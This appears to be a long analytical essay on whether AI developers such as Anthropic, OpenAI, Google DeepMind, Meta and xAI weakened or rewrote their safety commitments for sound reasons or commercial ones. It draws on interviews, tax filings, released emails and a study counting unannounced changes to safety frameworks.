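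The argument from politics has not yet been tested. Hubinger wrote in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that policies like Anthropic's had depended on turning into regulation. He thought this had become "extremely unlikely", so version 3.0 relied on transparency instead. If regulation becomes likely again, this reason for giving up the old commitments will no longer hold, and Anthropic should restore something like them or explain why it will not.

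The argument from weak tests is more awkward because the same kind of doubt led Anthropic to tighten its safeguards in 2025, when they were manageable, and to loosen its policy in 2026, when the alternative was to stop.

Karnofsky has an answer, because he says openly that he wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". By that standard, doubt can justify a safeguard that barely hurts the business without justifying a much more damaging pause. But then the weak tests only partly explain the change, since harm to the business was also part of the reasoning. It would be more revealing to know whether Anthropic would have kept its pause commitment on the same evidence if pausing had done the business very little harm.

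Nobody can observe whether a lab that loosened its commitments would have been just as willing to tighten them, and almost any lab would say that it would. Real cases are more useful. Eadicicco (2026) reports one in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*: in November, Anthropic decided to hold back new models while its safeguards caught up. The decision shows that evidence of rapid progress can still push Anthropic towards caution, but it applied to particular releases and did not restore the commitment that the company had dropped.

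### How an honest lab can fail and a biased one can pass

Labs mostly express their beliefs in words. Anthropic says its Risk Reports "quantify risk", but the headline claims in the August report use terms such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely". Nobody can calculate the squared difference between "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" unless each term stands for a stated number. In 2024 the company wrote that "quantitative predictions may become necessary", though it was discussing how far a model was from a dangerous threshold.

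Labs also choose which evidence to gather. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who ignores a piece of evidence can still pass their test, because her beliefs look like those of a person who never received it. Similarly, a lab that avoids commissioning a study it fears can respond rationally to every study it does commission.

A lab can mislead people further by choosing which studies to publish. Suppose a type of study wrongly finds a dangerous model safe 20 per cent of the time. A lab that runs five independent studies of such a model has a 67 per cent chance of at least one reassuring result. If it publishes only that one, a reader who applies the likelihood ratio for a single study will be much too reassured, even though the study is sound and accurately reported.

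Changed circumstances can have the opposite effect and make an honest lab look biased. Carlsmith gives an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is none, a sign one mile ahead will say so. Any waterfall has a 10 per cent chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is now 8 per cent. You will probably see no sign, and your risk will then rise to 10 per cent. You can predict this rise and still be rational.

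A lab that wrote its rules hoping rivals and governments would follow may be in a similar position. If it always thought they probably would not, it could expect to loosen several rules for the same reason as that hope faded. But such a shift should be small, as in the boat example, where the risk rises only from 8 to 10 per cent. When a lab makes a large change for a reason its leaders half expected, either the old policy promised more than they believed, or they were surprised by something else that they have not mentioned.

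Whether circumstances have changed depends on what people expected. In the discussion of version 3.0, one participant wrote that political will to slow AI had been "well short" of what many had hoped for. A critic replied that it was close to his own median forecast from 2023, or perhaps a little above it. The same politics gave the first participant a reason to change his mind, but not the second. Without a forecast written down in 2023, an outsider has to trust each man's memory of what he expected.

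Another commenter objected that AI companies' leaders help create political will by telling the public whether a pause is possible and desirable. Changed circumstances are therefore a weaker excuse for a lab that helped bring them about. This would apply to a lab that argued against regulation and then cited the lack of regulation as a reason to change its strategy.

### What a lab would have to write down

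Anthropic's safety Roadmap comes closest to the kind of record these tests need. When Anthropic set its goal for the automated system it finished in October, it gave a deadline, said how it would judge success and expressed "moderate confidence". If it had written 65 per cent instead, readers could eventually have checked whether it reached about 65 per cent of the goals to which it gave that probability.

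To make its changes of policy testable, a lab would need to record:

- **Questions with clear answers.** "Will two named competitors adopt this safeguard by July 2027?" works, while "Will the industry become more responsible?" does not.
- **A probability for each question on fixed dates.** The lab should record it even when nothing has changed, and name the people who gave it. If it records its beliefs only when it is about to revise a policy, nobody can see what it thought before it wanted the revision.
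- **What each possible result would do to the policy.** Before a study of outside testing begins, for example, the lab might write that it will cut the testing period from four weeks to two if the testers find nothing new, and extend it to six if they find two serious flaws. It should also say how likely it thinks each result is, because a 95 per cent chance of the convenient one would make the study a poor test.
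- **Every study it started.** This includes the ones it abandoned or did not publish.
- **The cause of each revision.** Readers could then tell whether ten weakened clauses reflect ten lessons or one.
- **What finally happened.** Augenblick and Rabin show that their comparison can survive gaps in the record, even when the forecaster chose which beliefs to disclose, as long as the final answer is included.

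A lab would need a manageable number of forecasts. A question that starts at 50 per cent and runs until the answer is clear produces an average movement of 0.25, so 12 such questions would reach the total of 3 that Augenblick and Rabin suggest as a minimum. If the questions started at 90 per cent, the lab would need 34.

Forecasts of catastrophe would help much less. A question that starts at 1 per cent produces an average movement of only about 0.01, so a lab would need roughly 300 of them, and waiting for that many answers is impractical. A lab would learn more from tracking the practical beliefs behind its policies, such as whether a safeguard will be ready on time, whether a competitor will copy it, or whether a new test will give a clear result.

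## Did the reasons come before the opportunity? Frontier models and openness

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published dated forecasts before its biggest reversals. But their founders gave interviews, announced plans and signed tax forms, and a lawsuit between OpenAI and its co-founder Elon Musk made many early emails public. These records are enough to apply two rougher tests.

A lab passes the prior-reason test if it recorded its reason before the change became profitable. It passes the even-application test if it also follows that reason where doing so costs money. Suppose a lab stops publishing its methods because they are dangerous. It passes the first test if it wrote about the danger before it had anything to sell, and the second if it also keeps dangerous products off the market.

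Both tests can mislead. Founders may see an opportunity years before it arrives, so even a reason they gave early can serve their interests. People also learn some things late, so a reason can be true even if it came after the opportunity. The reason also has to fit the change the lab made. For example, someone who explained in 2022 why a lab should stay close to its rivals has not explained why it should overtake them.

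### What Anthropic said in public

In March 2022, when Anthropic was about a year old and had no product, Dario Amodei described its approach to the frontier in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). Asked how Anthropic fitted into the race to build larger models, he said it needed large models for its safety research, but "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than anyone else's. He thought Anthropic should work on models "reasonably close to state of the art", set an example for other labs, and avoid stirring up excitement about the latest advances.

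He had a research reason for wanting large models. As models grow, their average performance improves smoothly, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. He said that a model with five billion parameters (learned values) always failed to add three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion succeeded 70 or 80 per cent of the time. To learn whether dangerous abilities might also appear suddenly, researchers have to study models large enough to show such jumps.

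A year later, in *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic kept this reason and described a trade-off. It had to make "every effort" to keep its research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic said it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It was now releasing Claude, which it had held back in 2022, because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

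Amodei gave an opinion about what the company should do, and Anthropic described an aim, but neither promised to stay behind. The closest thing to a rule is Anthropic's explanation for the timing of Claude's release. It had treated a large lead as a reason to hold a model back, so a reader could reasonably expect it to do so again, although it gave that explanation just as it stopped holding Claude back.

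### What investors and staff understood

The stronger version of the promise comes from private conversations, including some with the investor Dustin Moskovitz. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about a later model, reports that he understood the promise as "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The phrase "with a launch" limits the promise to releases, so Anthropic could still train the world's strongest model and keep it in-house. "Meaningfully" leaves room to argue about how large an advance counts. The post accepts that this was never a hard public commitment and that Anthropic might reasonably not feel bound by it, but criticizes Anthropic for never clearing up the confusion.

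A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the 2023 document, had recently heard an employee describe the strategy in similar terms. The employee said Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack so that its research would be relevant, but not at the very front, because that would speed up the race. The commenter found this plausibly reasonable but noticed that Anthropic seemed to have released Claude while it was still ahead of other public models.

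Hubinger remembered a looser strategy. Before he joined, he understood it as thinking carefully about when to release models, not as a rule against advancing the state of the art.

Nobody has produced a written assurance from that period. A participant in the discussion of *Anthropic AI made the right call* summarised the critics' case as including private assurances from senior staff, "although nobody has quotes". According to that summary, the staff implied that Anthropic would stay "behind/at the frontier". Staying behind the frontier and staying at it are different policies, because a company at the frontier will sometimes advance it.

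In her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei, while at the company, argued for scaling up its language model as fast as possible without releasing it immediately. Branwen's recollection that Anthropic would build frontier models but hold back the best ones fits that view. This makes the private accounts more believable, but it also means that Amodei may never have intended to limit what Anthropic trained.

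### From Claude 3 to the argument for leading

In April 2023, a month after publishing *Core views*, Anthropic was pitching investors on a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day, according to a pitch deck reported on by TechCrunch. The company planned to spend a billion dollars on it over 18 months. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view a year earlier that Anthropic shouldn't build models far bigger than other companies'.

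The pitch suggests a reason he had not given in the podcast's discussion of racing. If research on frontier models costs billions, a lab may have to sell frontier models to pay for it. That could be an honest response to changed circumstances, but Anthropic would have needed to tell the people who had heard the earlier plan that it had changed.

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and announced that it set new industry benchmarks. Its largest version, Opus, outperformed competitors on most common tests. This surprised people who had expected restraint, and an argument followed about whether the company had "meaningfully" advanced the frontier. Defenders replied that Opus was roughly level with GPT-4, by then a year old, except on a test of graduate-level science. One critic concluded over the following weeks that Opus was a meaningful advance, but thought Anthropic's marketing contradicted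 its assurances more clearly than the model did.

The complaint about marketing has better support than most of the others because it relies on a public statement rather than someone's memory of a private talk. Amodei had said in 2022 that Anthropic shouldn't build excitement about the latest advances, and the company was now advertising one.

Anthropic's later releases have routinely advanced the frontier. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Amodei now argues Anthropic's example influences others much more when the company is at the frontier. He already made a weaker version of this argument in the 2022 interview, where he said he wanted Anthropic to set a good example with models reasonably close to the best.

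The stronger version of the argument is older than Anthropic. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective at addressing AI's effects on society. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders worked at OpenAI at the time, so they presumably knew the argument. They may have rejected it when they left and later concluded that it was right. They may have always believed it but spoken more modestly to an audience that worried about racing. Or they may have found it more convincing once they had a product to sell.

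### How Anthropic's reasons hold up

The research reason passes the prior-reason test easily, because Amodei gave it in March 2022, before Anthropic gained nearly all of its current value. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts the company's value at about $4 billion in September 2023 and $965 billion in May 2026.

But the founders had interests other than money. Daniela Amodei said in the same Future of Life Institute interview that the team was known for GPT-3 and for scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as they grow. Under their theory, safety research required the work they were already best at. The theory could still be right, since people who understand large models are well placed to see their dangers, but a reason can be self-interested even if it came early.

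The research reason also explains only part of what Anthropic did. It justifies training frontier models, and perhaps selling enough of them to pay for the research, but not getting ahead of everyone else. The influence argument could justify that, but in 2022 Amodei used it only to argue for staying reasonably close to the front. Anthropic's reason for moving from near the front to first place came late.

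A reason given after the opportunity appeared may still be true. Amodei says he learned his from experience, which takes time. He could make this claim checkable by naming practices that rivals ignored when Anthropic was behind them and copied once it was ahead.

Anthropic's best-known success in influencing other companies is an awkward case for him. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when Claude 2 was, by Branwen's account, substantially weaker than GPT-4. OpenAI published its own framework before the end of that year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Governments were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. But this suggests that a lab near the frontier can set an example without having the most capable model.

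Anthropic earns some credit under the even-application test for 2022, when it kept Claude for research and let OpenAI reach the public first with ChatGPT. Nobody could be sure how large the market would be, so what Anthropic gave up is clearer in hindsight than it was at the time.

The influence argument is harder to test in this way, because a better model brings both influence and revenue. The useful cases are those where a lab has to choose between the two. Publishing a safety technique that competitors can copy may gain influence while giving away an advantage, and Daniela Amodei said in 2022 that Anthropic published its safety research partly so that others could adapt it. Another such case would be turning down a profitable product because it would set a bad example. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to around forty companies in April 2026 because it considered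 the model too dangerous for the public.

The most useful evidence would be a written release policy from 2022, or notes made during the talks with investors. One observer guessed that Anthropic changed its approach between late 2022 and early 2023, perhaps because ChatGPT had already intensified the race. If the company had written beforehand that it would reconsider its restraint once another company started racing, the case for honest updating would be strong. Without such a document, or an announcement of the change, outsiders can't tell whether the company revised its plan or reinterpreted a vague one to suit itself.

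### OpenAI's early plans to share less

OpenAI began with a public promise of openness. In its founding statement of December 2015, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced*, the non-profit said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world.

OpenAI's leaders were already planning exceptions. In emails that OpenAI (2024) released during the lawsuit, Sam Altman told Musk in November 2015 that the bylaws would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. He also planned to mention this rule in researchers' employment contracts.

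Ilya Sutskever, the research director, went further on 2 January 2016, about three weeks after the launch. His email, which Internal Tech Emails reproduces, discusses an article about a "hard takeoff", in which AI rapidly becomes overwhelmingly capable. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from the technology, and thought the company did not have to share the science. Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

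This is strong evidence on the prior-reason test. When Sutskever gave his safety reason, OpenAI was a non-profit with no product and no shareholders, and its leaders did not discuss becoming a for-profit until more than a year later. He also gave the reason privately, so it was not an excuse made for the public.

VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quotes the less flattering rest of his sentence, which says that sharing everything was right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". When OpenAI (2024) used the email to answer Musk, it cut the quotation just before that remark, although it also published copies of the emails.

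Sutskever therefore had a self-serving reason for being open at first and a safety reason for closing later. The openness was meant to attract people like those who joined in 2016 because of the founding statement, and they probably did not know that the research director expected it to end. The email makes it less likely that OpenAI invented its safety reason later, but it also makes the original promise look less sincere.

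OpenAI did later warn the public that it might share less. On an early mission page, from when it still listed Musk as a sponsor, OpenAI wrote that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private over safety concerns, but also that "We will not keep information private for private benefit". In the 2018 Charter, it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, while sharing safety research would become more important. A careful reader in 2018 could therefore expect OpenAI to become more secretive about dangerous work, but had no warning that it would keep secrets to stay ahead of competitors, which the mission page seemed to rule out.

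By the time of the Charter, OpenAI's leaders also had a commercial reason for secrecy, because a company that has to raise money on the strength of its results has less incentive to explain them to rivals. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that the organisation needed "the best AI results each year", many more chips and an overwhelming hardware advantage. That summer the leaders agreed with Musk that the next step was a for-profit.

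The need for money emerged late as a reason, but evidence supported it. When OpenAI was training an AI to play the video game Dota 2, a single experiment on a simplified version of the game used more than 1,000 processor cores. Sutskever told Musk that 95 per cent of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. He thought hardware for AGI might eventually cost up to $10 billion. OpenAI says its non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors. The leaders could not have known in 2015 what the Dota experiments would teach them. The need for money explains why they wanted investors, but not why they continued to explain secrecy to the public only in terms of safety and security.

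### GPT-2, GPT-4 and the models OpenAI gave away

OpenAI first acted prominently on its safety reason in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model for fear of misuse. It then released the model in stages over the rest of the year. Tech Trenches credits Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, with making the public case for this. Amodei led the team that built the model.

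GPT-2 is the best evidence that OpenAI would withhold something for safety alone, because the company had no commercial language model to protect. OpenAI also released the full model for free that November, which a company interested only in profit might not have done. Still, the episode was not entirely free of commercial interest. Withholding a supposedly dangerous model attracts publicity, and OpenAI announced its for-profit arm a month after withholding GPT-2. Hao reports that staff demonstrated an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates in April, while the company was seeking investment from Microsoft.

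In March 2023, OpenAI openly added competition to its reasons for being less open. The GPT-4 technical report leaves out the model's size, hardware, training data and training methods, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition was then a more important reason than safety, though he expected this to change.

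That was candid, but it conflicts with the promise on the early mission page. OpenAI could answer that its revenue pays for a mission that benefits everyone, so the secrecy is not for private benefit, but this defence would justify keeping almost anything valuable secret. A better answer is that the details would help other companies build powerful models sooner, which is a danger in itself. But if that was the main concern, OpenAI would probably have given safety as its first reason when it explained the decision.

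The GPT-4 report gives the same two reasons, competition and safety, for all the details it leaves out, but they don't fit every item equally well. A description of the training methods might help both a competitor and someone dangerous. A competitor could learn a good deal about costs from the model's size, but a criminal who can't afford to train such a model would have little use for it. Under the even-application test, a lab moved mainly by safety would publish the harmless details even when competitors would like to see them. OpenAI's silence about GPT-4's size is therefore better evidence of commercial caution than its silence about methods.

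OpenAI kept sharing some safety work, as the Charter had said it would. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists the Preparedness Framework among the year's publications and the GPT-4 report as "widely-impactful research", without mentioning how much the report leaves out. The 2024 return lists two papers on red teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its flaws, and a method for teaching models the text of safety rules. These publications support OpenAI's account of itself, though publishing them probably hurt OpenAI less than publishing how it built GPT-4 would have.

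In August 2025 OpenAI partly reversed course by releasing two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since GPT-2. Before the release, it trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even then the model did not reach the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. The release counts in OpenAI's favour, since a lab that closes its models because they are dangerous ought to open the ones that pass such a test.

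The timing also suited OpenAI's business. In January, less than two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model for anyone to download, Altman wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. Two days after releasing the open models, OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 and kept its weights private. A cautious lab and a purely commercial one would both give away the weaker models and keep the strongest private, because the strongest are usually the most dangerous and the most valuable.

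On the whole, the record suggests that OpenAI had honestly planned to publish less for safety reasons, but that withholding details for commercial reasons was mission drift. Its leaders expected from the start to publish less as AI became more dangerous, and in 2019 they did so before they had much to sell. OpenAI publicly cited competition only once secrecy had become valuable, and this reason contradicted something it had told the public. OpenAI could reduce the remaining doubt by saying which details of GPT-4 it withheld for which reason, and by releasing records of the discussions in which it made those decisions.

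### The word "safely" in a tax form

The disappearance of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement is the easiest of these changes to check, because American non-profits must describe their mission in a public tax return every year. The tax authority can use that description to judge whether an organisation should keep its tax exemption. Willison (2026) collected the wording from every return for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

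| Tax year | Change to the mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2016 | In the first version, OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" and "openly share" its plans, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2018 | It drops the sentence about sharing openly |
| 2020 | It shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | It will now build and deploy safe AI itself, instead of helping the world to do so |
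| 2022 | It adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | It keeps a single sentence, which mentions neither safety nor financial return |

Gioino writes that "safely" appeared in every earlier filing. OpenAI had used the word for only two tax years, but the broader point is correct because every earlier version mentioned safe AI in some form. Altman signed OpenAI's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* in November 2025, after the company had restructured. The return gives the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", without the word "safely". On the next page, a passage about a new safety committee still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity".

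OpenAI had already used the short sentence in its 2018 Charter. Brockman and Sutskever repeated it in *The OpenAI Mission* in March 2019, on the day the company announced its for-profit arm. It was also the purpose stated in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argued in April 2025 for keeping the non-profit in control. So for years OpenAI gave the public a short mission without "safely" and the tax authority a longer one, until it used the short one in its 2024 return.

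This makes the missing word weak evidence of drift. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, disagrees. He wrote that OpenAI was explicitly signalling that it prioritised profits over safety, and Gioino quotes his warning that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it. OpenAI says "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

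A legal duty outside the mission statement partly answers Ebrahim's worry about accountability. Not For Private Gain's *November update* reports that state attorneys general made OpenAI write its charitable mission into the founding certificate of the new for-profit company. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only that mission. This duty is more specific than the word "safely" in a tax return. The campaigners who had opposed the original plan called it a "critical foundational requirement".

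The more revealing deletion is "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI kept that phrase in every tax return from 2016 to 2023, even after it created a for-profit arm. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion that, Gioino reports, would turn into debt unless the company restructured. By then the phrase was plainly untrue, so removing it made the tax return more accurate. But OpenAI did not mention this deletion in the explanation Gioino quotes, and readers who focused on "safely" could easily overlook it.

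OpenAI had described its need for capital years before this deal, so a reason for seeking investors was already on record. It is still unknown who shortened the mission statement and why they did it in that return. Drafts and board minutes might show whether a lawyer was tidying up inconsistent wording or the directors wanted to loosen a constraint. To apply the even-application test, outsiders would need to know how the directors treat their new duty when a safety decision would reduce the company's revenue.

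## What the record of rewritten safety policies shows

Safety frameworks are harder to compare than one-sentence mission statements because they run to many pages, and a company may change dozens of commitments in one revision. Most readers therefore rely on the company's own summary of the changes. In September 2026, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, published the first systematic measurement of how much those summaries leave out.

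### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and anything each company had published about its revisions. Only seven had issued more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven developers and recorded 710 instances of commitments.

Zhu defined a commitment as any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" down to "may". Zhu compared each commitment in the older version of a policy with the newer version and recorded whether the company had retained, strengthened, weakened, or removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. Commitments with no earlier counterpart counted as additions. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu coded it as weakened.

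Finally, Zhu compared each material change with the company's own account of it. Microsoft, for example, used to promise a discussion every six months about how to improve its framework. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, and told readers it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Readers could tell from this that the schedule had changed, but not that the discussions could become less frequent, so Zhu coded the change as partly announced. It would have counted as announced if Microsoft had stated the direction of the change, and as silent if Microsoft had not mentioned the schedule.

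The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's account does not identify. It has two forms, which differ in how they treat partly announced changes:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu could calculate rates only for the other eight pairs. Those contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and left 118 silent. The strict rate is therefore 64 per cent and the lenient rate 30 per cent.

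### Which changes the companies announced

Across all twelve pairs, the companies materially changed 306 existing commitments, and weakened, removed or relocated 75 per cent of them. They also added 173 new commitments. If those are included, the weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up slightly less than half of all material changes. These counts can't establish whether the additions compensated for the losses, because a promise to pause counts the same as a promise to hold a meeting.

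On the strict reading, companies were silent on 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. The gap appeared in seven of the eight pairs, though some of those pairs have very few strengthenings, and OpenAI's has only two.

The gap almost disappears on the lenient reading, where the figures are 33 and 30 per cent. Companies were about equally likely to omit a weakening or a strengthening altogether. The gap arises because they more often mentioned a weakening without making clear that it was one.

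Google DeepMind also accounts for much of the gap. Over two revisions, it identified none of its 23 weakenings on the strict reading, but it identified 11 of its 17 strengthenings. The other companies failed to identify 65 per cent of their weakenings and 59 per cent of their strengthenings. The pooled result is therefore weaker evidence about the industry in general than it first appears.

Longer explanations were not reliably more informative. Google DeepMind's 358-word account of one revision listed six separate items and had the lowest strict rate of the eight pairs, at 48 per cent. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long and had a strict rate of 67 per cent. Rates tended to be lower when companies listed more separate items, but eight pairs are too few to measure this precisely.

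Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification for material changes to their safety policies. Zhu found a strict rate of 60 per cent in the three pairs completed before then and 67 per cent in the five completed afterwards. This is too few pairs to establish the law's effect, but there is no sign in them that it helped. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every change.

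### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it made 86 material changes, by Zhu's count. It weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. In its own account of the rewrite, Anthropic disclosed 28 of the changes. For another 31, it mentioned that something in that area had changed, but not what or in which direction. It left out the remaining 27. On the strict reading, both of these last two groups count as silent changes, for a total of 58.

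Anthropic was open about the most important change, the end of the training pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explained at length why Anthropic was giving up commitments that one company could not keep alone, so Zhu coded this change as announced. Anthropic also dropped a promise to delete model weights it could not protect. Zhu coded that as announced too, because the promise belonged to the same class of commitments. This was generous, since few readers would have guessed that the class included it.

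Anthropic only partly announced the change to its testing schedule. It announced a new timetable for Risk Reports but did not say that it was dropping the old trigger for a full assessment, which was a fourfold increase in effective compute.

In one of the silent changes, Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In version 2.2 of its policy, the only entry was cyber operations, such as finding unknown software flaws and building complex malware. Two months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding such flaws. Anthropic was evidently still worried about the danger, but if it stopped worrying, outsiders could no longer point to that promise.

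Anthropic also moved its security audit commitments into its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, without telling readers of the new policy where to find them. The old text described independent testing by "industry-renowned" experts, while the new text promises regular testing and independent review in more general terms. Zhu could not retrieve three earlier versions of the compliance framework because Anthropic had withdrawn them, so readers cannot check Anthropic's published list of changes between those versions.

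Anthropic has published a redline, a copy of the policy with every edit marked, for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0. The reason may be that the rewrite was so thorough that almost every line would have been marked, but Anthropic could still have listed the commitments it removed. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company's October 2024 promise to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a change log. The account of version 3.0 falls well short of that promise.

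The next revision, version 3.1, was smaller. Anthropic described it as two minor clarifications and some style edits. Zhu found five material changes, four that weakened the policy and one that added to it. The redline marks all five, but someone who read only Anthropic's written summaries would have missed one and learned only the general subject of another.

### Edits by other companies

The other frameworks contain changes that are small on the page but affect what an outsider could hold the company to.

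| Company and date | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | What the company told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Continue to "enable external research and government access" for testing | Use outside evaluators at its own discretion | Nothing about this among its twelve listed changes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for AI progress speeding up, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | The same threshold measured against "historical rates", with no figure | It had "sharpened" its definitions |
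| xAI, August 2025 | Have outside teams test its safeguards | It "may" show outside teams unredacted versions of its publications | Nothing |
| xAI, June 2026 | Deploy a system only if it lies less than half the time on a set test | Decide whether each risk is acceptable, with no figure | Nothing |
| Meta, April 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | The change, in plain words |

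Google DeepMind may have had a good reason to drop its figure. There is no agreed way to measure whether AI progress has doubled, and a precise number can give false confidence. But "sharpened" is a poor description of the edit, and the company can now argue for longer about whether it has reached the threshold.

In June 2026, xAI dropped the same limit it had declined to apply to its coding model the previous August. If xAI had concluded that the test was a bad measure of honesty, it could have published that finding. Without any explanation, readers cannot tell whether xAI had learned the test was flawed or found it inconvenient.

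Meta's 2026 edit substantially weakened its framework, but Meta described the change accurately, so anyone who thinks it unwise can object. Meta was less careful in March 2025, when it replaced the framework's published file and deleted words so that the framework covered models that exceeded the frontier but not those that only matched it. It didn't change the version number, so copies of "version 1.1" downloaded a few weeks apart could contain different commitments.

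OpenAI openly listed one loosened rule in its April 2025 revision but not another. The listed clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. The unlisted change is a new footnote under which models adapted from one below OpenAI's "High" danger threshold ordinarily need no additional safeguards. The listed clause is arguably more embarrassing, which suggests that OpenAI was not simply hiding whatever looked worst.

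### How far to trust the counts

Language models did most of the coding. A system based on Anthropic's Claude made the first pass, and Zhu checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and a sample of the rest. Claude models then repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined every row where they disagreed with the existing codes. No other person coded the documents independently. Zhu also wrote the rules and had a hypothesis to test.

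Some findings held up better than others when checked. Two further Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows and largely agreed with Zhu about whether a change was material and whether it was a weakening. They agreed less about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. After Zhu's re-examination, the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent. A human coder could plausibly change the lenient rate substantially again.

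The study uses models from a company it criticises, which is awkward, but there is no obvious sign of favouritism, and Zhu has published the documents and codes so that others can redo the work. The models all come from one family, so they may misread the documents in the same ways.

The rates also depend on how finely one divides a policy. If Anthropic rewrites a paragraph containing three promises and describes the rewrite in one vague sentence, that can count as three silent changes. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. There is also no comparison with other industries, so nobody knows whether banks or drug companies would do better.

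Even the coding of the pause commitment is debatable. In version 2.0, Anthropic said it would try interim measures before pausing, if they gave the same assurance and were quicker to put in place. Zhu counts this as a silent weakening of the 2023 promise. That is fair, but Anthropic had not abandoned pausing. Version 2.2 still required the company to stop training a model as capable as one it could not yet secure.

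### Oversight or embarrassment

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations, neither of which requires anyone to lie. One is structural secrecy, which Vaughan used to explain the Challenger launch and which would produce incomplete changelogs by accident. The people who write the changelog know their general aim, such as making safeguard rules less prescriptive, so they describe that aim and overlook many of the individual promises that changed as a result. This fits the large number of partly announced changes, but it doesn't explain why companies would be vaguer about changes that weaken their policies.

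Zhu thinks decoupling better fits the gap between 70 and 52 per cent. A decoupled organisation presents one structure to outsiders while its real work follows another. Its policy is partly for show, so staff will tend to advertise new commitments and say less about those they have loosened. Zhu does not infer intent, because the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about what they have added.

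Given how much of that gap comes from Google DeepMind, structural secrecy explains more of the record than decoupling does. Companies did not point out about half of their own improvements, which they had no reason to hide. DeepMind is the best candidate for decoupling, but it may have left changes out because its announcements were short and had room only for the highlights. Drafts of a changelog would help to separate the two explanations. If an early draft listed a weakening and somebody cut it, the omission would be hard to explain as an oversight.

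The rate for strengthenings also limits how much evidence of drift one silent weakening can provide. Suppose that companies innocently overlook weakenings as often as they overlook strengthenings, which is 52 per cent of the time. A lab that had drifted and concealed every weakening would then be silent only about 1.9 times as often as an honest one, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1.9. For changes missing from the account altogether, the innocent rate is 30 per cent and the limit is about 3.4. A silent weakening is therefore some evidence of drift, but not enough to establish it.

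### Two assessments by safety organisations

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

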